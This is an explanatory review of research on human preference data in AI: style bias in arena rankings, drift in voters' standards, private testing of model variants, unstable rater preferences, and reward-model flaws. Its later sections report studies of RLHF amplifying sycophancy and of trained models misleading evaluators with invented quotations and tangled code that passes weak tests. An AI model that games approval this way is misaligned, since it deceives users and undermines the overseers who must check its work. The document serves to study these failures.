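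They fitted two main versions of the formula. The formatting model covers bold, headers, lists, emoji and code blocks. The joint model adds length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. Their main measure of variety is the share of distinct words within a 50-word window that slides through the answer, which makes it almost independent of the answer's length.

Zilinskas and colleagues report each result as a change in the odds of winning. Two otherwise equal models have odds of 1 to 1. If a one standard deviation increase in bold text goes with 19% higher odds, the odds become 1.19 to 1, and the probability of winning is 1.19 / 2.19, or about 54.3%. The last column below converts the joint model's results to probabilities in the same way.

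| One standard deviation more | Change in odds, formatting model | Change in odds, joint model | Chance of winning, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% | 52.0% |
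| Vocabulary variety | not included | +16.8% | 53.9% |

Length looks less important here than on Arena, but the coefficients are not comparable because LMSYS used the difference in length relative to the total, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference. The figure for each feature also depends on which other features are included in the analysis. Bold tested alone went with 27.0% higher odds, but that figure also reflects the headers, lists and extra length that tend to accompany bold text. The figures for bold and vocabulary variety changed least between versions of the analysis. It isn't clear that vocabulary variety is a feature of style, since an answer that covers more topics or uses the correct technical terms also has more varied words.

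Readability scores added little to the joint model. The theory of processing fluency suggests that voters mistake ease of reading for quality, in which case answers that were easier to read should have won more often. But the formulas behind these scores are crude, and two of the three were designed for English.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the joint model, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote when the user had asked one question before voting, and 3.1% when the user had asked more. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Visible formatting may influence voters less once they have seen the models follow instructions and respond to corrections, because they then have more to judge by. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who stop in their questions or patience.

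The association with bold also appeared in all 14 subjects tested separately. It was largest for politics and government (63.7% higher odds), law (43.9%) and health (36.0%), and smallest for education (15.0%). The ranking of subjects is uncertain because some had few votes.

An advantage of three or four percentage points in a single vote can move a model a long way in a ranking. On the 400-point scale, 11% higher odds are worth about 18 points, and a model that habitually uses a lot of bold text has some advantage in most of its votes. The joint adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public ranking has its own style control. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

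### Bias or a sign of quality?

These coefficients don't show that voters made mistakes, because style can be a merit or accompany one. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer to a hard question both longer and more likely to be right. In that case, controlling for length removes part of the model's real advantage.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven capability benchmarks to test whether style control brings rankings closer to independent measures of ability. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation across 38 matching models was 0.717 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after the joint adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowered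 the correlation on all seven benchmarks. The joint adjustment lowered it on six and raised it on one, for which only ten models were available.

There is no sign that style control improved agreement with the benchmarks, as it should have if it simply removed a bias. The differences are also too uncertain to show that adjustment makes a ranking worse, because the interval for the effect of the formatting adjustment included zero for each benchmark. The Epoch comparison did not cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, the two models that moved furthest among the examples from the public ranking.

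Benchmarks also can't show whether voters are biased. The most capable models might format heavily because their developers trained them on human preferences. The unadjusted ranking would then agree with the benchmarks partly because voters like formatting, even if formatting made no answer better. On Compar:IA, models that used more bold, lists and headers on average did tend to have higher unadjusted ratings, with a correlation of 0.60.

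To separate the two explanations, an arena would have to show randomly chosen voters the same answer with and without its formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending one. In the meantime, they suggest that arenas publish adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two positions shows how much its rank depends on the adjustment, but not which position is right.

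### Voters become harder to please

Changes in voters can also change how they vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and models with published weights, and tracked the verdicts on the same pairs of models from month to month. Voters did not know which models they were judging, so a model's reputation for being out of date can't explain a harsher verdict.

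For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site, the share went from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the models had become much better.

Harder questions could produce the same pattern. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the questions reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.63 points. For easy questions in English, the rise was still 1.30 points. The data don't include the text of the questions, so these checks may have missed some changes in what people asked.

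The rise also appeared when Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared the same voters over time (1.90 points a month), so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. They tracked voters by network address, which identifies people imperfectly. New users who arrived later were also harsher in their first vote, which suggests that they brought higher expectations from other AI products. We can't tell from the votes whether people had become better evaluators, more able to notice an answer's faults, or just demanded more of it.

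Choices between two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. That share had fallen during 2023, but few people voted then. Arena-style rankings are therefore fairly safe from the drift, especially since the usual method counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model.

Changes in users' standards also affect ratings of single answers. An answer that a user rejected in August 2024 might have satisfied a similar user a year earlier, so a developer who pools thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from both years mixes two standards. A company whose approval ratings fall may also wrongly conclude that its model has deteriorated when only the users have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend continuing to collect ratings for some unchanged models and subtracting the trend in those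 ratings. In their test on 18 models, which used only votes on other models to measure the trend, this reduced the average monthly rise in ratings from 1.40 points to 0.19.

Their study doesn't test whether voters' taste for style also changed. Arena's two published coefficients for length, 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, are too close to suggest that it did.

### Models built to win votes

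Developers who know what voters like can build models to suit them. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and users questioned the Arena score of one version, Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operator called Meta's entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator released more than 2,000 of the disputed votes and added the publicly downloadable version of Maverick. In the analysis by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, the customised version was among the models that dropped after they controlled for style, emoji and tone, so some of its appeal was associated with those features.

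Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the run-up to the release. Google had tested ten. A developer could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result.

This practice raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck, and the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. If a developer tested 27 identical models and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered the same model on Arena twice under different names and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between.

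The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten variants added about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 added about 50. Arena replied that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also notes that the two scores for the identical models lie within each other's margins of error. They do, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from that random variation.

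New votes correct for luck, but not for real differences in how much voters like each variant. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though these margins of error overlap too. Arena considers it a benefit that its tests help developers find their best model, but that depends on why voters prefer the winning variant. If they prefer it for its longer answers or warmer tone, private testing selects for style.

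The two sides also disagree about training on arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of their models' training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, which would give these companies an advantage. Arena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the trained models.

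Both sides have a stake in this dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* acknowledges that many of its authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The site's operator, then called LMArena, became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million. In its funding announcement, it promised model developers feedback from its users to help them improve their models.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. This addresses scores that are high by luck, but not the advantage developers gain by tuning a model to voters' tastes. Style control can reduce that advantage only for features that someone has thought to measure, and developers can look for others.

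## How stable are the preferences that raters report?

Analysts who fit the Bradley-Terry model to votes assume that each rater has a preference and reports it with some random error. Psychologists have long doubted that people always have a preference to report. If a rater forms an opinion only when asked, how the answers look and how the question is worded can influence it.

### Preferences made on the spot

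Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which two equivalent ways of asking produced opposite answers. In one, people at a Las Vegas casino considered two bets with the same average payoff. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. About half of the people chose each bet. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the prize when naming a price, because both are amounts of money, and more on the odds when choosing. The reversals persisted with larger stakes but eventually disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

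Preferences between AI answers can also depend on how raters are asked. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two methods gave inconsistent verdicts on 58% of 500 comparisons, which the researchers attribute to annotators noticing different qualities when they see two answers together. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed the preferences participants expressed by changing the interface and the participants' training. Those participants compared sequences of actions, not chatbot answers.

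A preference formed this way may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, but returned to where they had started within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The most direct test with chatbots is a small one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons between answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but the difference could be chance in so small a sample. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

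### Defending a rejected answer

Choice blindness is failing to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for the alternative. Petter Johansson and colleagues described it in 2005, after they secretly swapped photographs of faces and found that people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI answers in *Aligning to Illusions*.

Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset. They saw the two answers side by side and clicked on the better one. On half of the trials, a new page then showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain their choice. Four times per participant, this was the answer they had rejected. The page did not label the answer A or B or show the other one, so participants could discover the swap only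 by remembering what they had chosen. In 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), the explanation did not mention a mix-up, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected.

One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped answer wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Such invented reasons were less common than one might expect from the 91% figure. Only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 69 described the answer the participant had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace to either ("Good response. I like it"). AI models did most of this sorting, followed by a manual check.

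People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a face experiment with 32 people in Singapore, participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately. After the experimenters asked about problems at the end, 75% of participants had reported at least one. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people looking at swapped pictures. Pupils widened more than usual even when people did not report the swap, which Grassi and colleagues take as evidence that these people had noticed it. Some of their comparisons include few people, and a wider pupil doesn't prove conscious awareness.

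Wu replies that it makes no difference to training whether raters miss a swap or notice it and stay silent, because a rating platform records their labels and not their pupil responses. That would be right if the platform itself were swapping labels. But it doesn't show whether preferences are stable, because someone who notices a swap and stays silent may still prefer the original answer. Wu also did not ask participants to choose again.

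The experiment shows that a plausible written explanation is weak evidence that a rater had a settled reason for the choice, but 91% is not an error rate for preference data. The experimenter, not an AI, made the swap, and only after the participant had chosen. The sample was small, and the texts were unfamiliar and unimportant to the participants. Professional platforms also often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

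### Training on swapped labels

Wu then tested how much unreliable labels harm a reward model by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained one model with 86 million parameters and another with 2 billion, and measured their accuracy and reward margin on 8,552 untouched pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the answer the original rater chose. The reward margin is the average difference between the two rewards.

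Wu halved the small model's margin by swapping 16.3% of the labels, and the larger model's by swapping 32.6%. Accuracy fell much more slowly than the margin.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Correlation of reward with answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Simple arithmetic explains why the two measures separate. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share s of the labels is swapped at random. The labels then favour A with probability

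½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

If p is 70% and s is 30%, this comes to 58%. A still wins, so a model that learns the new odds is just as accurate as before, but the reward difference that fits those odds falls from 0.85 to 0.32. The labels are uninformative about which answer is better only when s is 50%.

A smaller margin is therefore partly a sensible response to less reliable data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. On one dataset, flipping 30% brought the models' predicted probabilities closer to their real accuracy. Wu responds by testing how the reward models choose between answers. Each model picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the benefit of picking shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, reaching zero at 50%. The models trained on flipped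 labels still gave their picks higher scores as the number of answers increased. The reward model trained on unflipped labels judged the picks, so the test measures agreement with that model, not quality as people see it.

The last column of the table is relevant to style because it shows that reward followed length more closely as the labels lost information, at least up to 30% swapped. Wu's summary gives a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but the 0.16 is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the 0.39 is a rank correlation at 50% swapped. The Pearson correlation peaks at 0.29. Raters' taste can't explain the rank correlation at 50%, since those labels carried no information about what raters liked.

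### Why close calls matter most

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across the data. *The right face at the wrong place* notes that, in standard choice-blindness studies, the strength of a person's preference influences whether they detect a swap. Wu found the same pattern in AI judges, which more readily accepted a false account of their choice when their preference had been weak. Style can also most easily sway a choice when two answers are about equally good in substance.

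Wu compared two ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping those with the largest reward margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. The small model reversed its preference on 23% of the test pairs after the large-margin swaps and on 40% after the small-margin swaps. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing more to learning. In Bradley-Terry training, a correctly labelled pair changes the rewards in proportion to 1 − sigmoid(margin), which is 0.5 when the rewards are equal but only about 0.05 when they differ by 3. Once a model has learned an obvious distinction, further examples teach it little, and it depends on close pairs to learn finer distinctions. The formula doesn't fully explain the result, though, because a wrongly labelled clear pair changes the rewards most (0.95 for the same difference of 3).

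The test also overstates the errors undecided raters would make, because Wu reversed every label in the closest 30%, whereas raters tossing a coin would get about half of them right. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a seemingly opposite result, that flipping the labels on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength improved a reward model. But the paper presents its measure as a way to find incorrect labels. If those labels were incorrect, flipping them corrected the data, which would not be true of flipping a correct label on a close call.

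Other evidence suggests that random labels reduce accuracy more on hard comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of labels with random ones left reward models competitive with those trained on clean data. When the share rose to 75%, accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 93.0% to 87.2%, but accuracy on difficult ones fell from 67.8% to 54.8%, close to chance. Overall accuracy can hide this loss if most test pairs are easy.

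### Which raters to count

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether raters have a preference before deciding how to combine their answers. The paper borrows the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where it means an answer from someone who has no real opinion. One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The paper distinguishes non-attitudes from preferences that raters construct on the spot, which carry some information about what they care about.

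The "Hello" case comes from a group of 44 selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such swings are. A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea. Its annotators rated how harmful prompts were, including three pairs that made essentially the same request in different words. Scores within a pair differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

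When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency was not just random error around a shared view. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half.

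Ghafouri and colleagues used an unusual measure of inconsistency, dividing the variance of each annotator's ratings of prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about protecting one's privacy and 95 to a request for help with stalking would look inconsistent, even though the distinction is sensible. Dropping half of the annotators at random would also flip some borderline verdicts. The result shows that harm labels can depend heavily on which annotators the developer counts, but it doesn't show that the more consistent annotators are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

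### When unstable answers still add up

A group's average can be stable even if its members change their answers. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) gave 30 questions to 30 new participants and found that their average answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. With slightly different wording and another 30 people, the correlation was 0.97. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves, and the preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly (0.975 with the advertisements labelled and 0.966 without). Individuals can also be consistent when the question is clear. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they later saw a pair again in reverse order, no rating changed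 by more than one point.

A rater whose choices vary still provides information. Someone who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn that preference from enough choices. This works only if the things that sway raters vary from one occasion to the next, so that they cancel out. If every rater sees the same polished answer, averaging won't remove the bias they share, and two halves of the biased group will agree with each other. Developers also need enough judgements on similar pairs. Reward models can pool these across a large dataset, which helps to explain why random flips do so little harm, but a panel of five deciding whether one prompt is harmful has much less to average. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a separate chance of a flipped label for each pair instead of assuming one rate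 for all.

### What the rater is there to do

Whether instability is a fault depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has. If raters extend the designers' judgement, any wavering is an error that the designers can correct. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a rough standard for choosing raters. This works only if the designers' own judgements are stable, which they could check by judging some pairs twice.

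If raters provide evidence about a fact, such as a drug dose, someone who gives two different verdicts on the same answer must have been wrong at least once. Using experts and combining several raters' verdicts can help, provided raters are right more often than not. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, its members' indecision is part of the answer. Coyne recommends recording the percentage on each side instead of only the majority verdict. Removing undecided people would make the community look more certain than it is.

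Unstable preferences cause the most trouble when raters have the authority to decide, a role that Coyne thinks suits politically controversial questions. Excluding inconsistent raters makes the panel less representative of the public, which weakens its claim to that authority. In PluriHarms, keeping only the more consistent half would have given stricter raters more say over what counts as harmful. Even if designers keep everyone, raters may form their preferences while reading the answers, and whoever controls the presentation then has some of the authority that was supposed to belong to the public.

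## Does training on human approval make models more convincing than correct?

In most of the experiments described so far, people's judgments had no effect on the answers they were judging. During training, the developer uses those judgments to adjust the model so that it writes more of whatever earned approval. If evaluators slightly prefer confident or polished answers, training could amplify that preference, and the model could get better at winning approval without getting better at being right.

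### The argument in steps

The argument has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. Raters favour a style even when it makes an answer no better. Experiments and votes give some support to this for confident tone, length and formatting, although votes alone can't separate taste from real merit.
2. The reward model learns to treat the style as a sign of a good answer. Controlled tests on several reward models support this.
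3. Training against the reward model makes the AI use the style more. This follows from the mathematics of training, and experiments confirm it for agreement with the user.
4. People then find the AI's wrong answers harder to spot. The main experiment with human evaluators found a large effect, but other researchers have found serious problems in the way it trained its models.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training turns a preference into behaviour. Developers usually reward the model for high-scoring answers but penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

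P_after(y) ∝ P_before(y) × e^(β r(y))

P_before(y) and P_after(y) are the probabilities that the model writes answer y before and after training, r(y) is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

In the earlier example, raters choose the polished one of two equally correct answers 65% of the time, so polish adds about 0.62 units of reward. Training multiplies the odds of a polished answer by e^(0.62β). If half of the model's answers were polished before training, a β of 1 raises that share to 65%, the same as the raters' preference. A β of 5 raises it to 96%, even though raters chose the less polished answer 35% of the time.

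In the formula, training shifts probability among answers the model could already have written, so a model that almost never endorses a user's false belief has little sycophancy to amplify. Likewise, if every answer a model can produce to a question is wrong, accuracy can't cause differences in reward, and training can only change how the answers look and how well argued they are.

A reward model can favour correction overall even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average difference in reward depends on the average log-odds of winning (the natural logarithm of the odds), which gives great weight to lopsided comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable answer to the correcting one 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the false belief is dangerous. The average log-odds for the agreeable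 answer is then −0.09, so the correcting answer gets the higher reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several ordinary replies. Picking from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where endorsing replies had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

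Optimisation therefore also amplifies honesty when the reward model favours it, as it did for most questions in these tests. The replies were written under explicit instructions to endorse or correct, so the 30% to 40% figure may not hold for replies a chatbot would normally write. The average score is also a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeable replies with very high scores can outweigh the rest.

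Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may hold the false belief. Arena voters and users who press a thumbs-up button both rate answers to their own questions, but the researchers didn't test the idea. They also derived a penalty for endorsing false beliefs that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. They have not yet tried the penalty, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

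### What reward models learn about style

A reward model might score long answers higher because they are long or because they contain more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated these two explanations for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The study used counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared these two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

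For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs because these required specialist knowledge. Four open reward models scored the same pairs.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Random guessing would disagree about half the time, so the models were not much better than chance at predicting people's choices when the answers differed in little but style. The 39.4% figure does not measure their error rate on ordinary comparisons, where answers also differ in substance. The human judgments were also noisy, with agreement between judges ranging from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness.

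Conflict varied widely around the average. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only 12.6% for lists, which people liked about as much as the reward models did. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer used a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. But on the counterfactual pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12 on average) and positively with the reward models' preferences (+0.36).

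This result complicates the argument, because the reward models did not simply copy a consistent human preference. Jargon, for instance, may have appeared in the training data mostly in answers that were better for other reasons, such as expert knowledge. A reward model that learned to favour jargon would then overrate answers that used it without the expertise. Raters can therefore give a reward model a bias towards a style that they do not have themselves.

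Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models by training them further on edited answer pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, which was still labeled as rejected. After training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, the models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models chose the version with the feature and how often people did fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

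| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the version with the feature, points | Change in conflict with the human majority, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The reward models' agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, and may have become slightly worse for sycophancy and lists. The models' preference for these last two features had been no stronger than people's, and training on the extra pairs weakened it. The method also assumes that adding a feature can't make a rejected answer better than the chosen one, which is doubtful for lists, since people usually preferred them. The study did not use the repaired reward models to train a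 chatbot, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot's answers would improve.

### An experiment on human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

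The models, with 7 billion parameters each, first learned the tasks from examples and then went through reinforcement learning with one of three reward signals:

- a task-specific reward model for reading, which imitated earlier human verdicts on answers and the arguments for them;
- a general reward model for reading, which had learned from Arena votes;
- an automatic reward for programming, which a program earned by passing the two simplest tests.

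The programming reward imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two humans.

Thirty-five evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computing or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from a model before or after reinforcement learning.

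| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved, even though approval rose in all three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare errors on the same questions. Evaluators did not seem to put less effort into judging the trained models' work. Those who judged reading answers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's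 work (558 seconds against 540).

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had misled them. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for one answer and then the other. After training, its invented evidence was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. One reply defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. False quotations are faults of substance, not just style, but they show how an argument can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

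The programs misled people in a different way. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied on their own tests. One incorrect program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. People missed errors because the code was hard to read, which is the opposite of what processing fluency would predict.

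Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So the harm came from what the training rewarded, and reinforcement learning alone doesn't make wrong answers this convincing.

### The critique and the reply

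Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment. They had planned to build on it, but became suspicious when their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

The cause appeared to be missing information. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. According to a longer version of the critique, GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and found that the shortened ones had too little information to settle the question in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. The model in training could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check it because it was never given the passage.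 This left the model in training with almost no way to earn more reward except by sounding more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the reward model based on Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

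Another of their runs complicates the explanation. They kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. When they reran the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. In this run it stayed close to chance, as one would expect, but did not fall. The newer model or the new instructions must have removed part of the original pattern, so the critique goes too far in attributing that pattern entirely to the missing text. A reward that rises while accuracy stays flat is also compatible with wrong answers becoming more persuasive.

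Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so they can't say whether the errors that remained after the repair were easier or harder to spot. Suppose these errors were as convincing as the ones Wen and colleagues measured, with people accepting 70.2% of them, up from 46.7%. With accuracy at 49% before training and 72% after it, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would still fall from about 24% to 20%, even though people would be much worse at catching any particular error.

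The programming task had milder faults. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the models for this task, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

In the longer version, Wen and colleagues reply that they gave the reward models flaws on purpose, to imitate supervisors who have too little time to check a long text. They still regard the deception as unintended because they never instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for it. They add that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts as the leading laboratories do.

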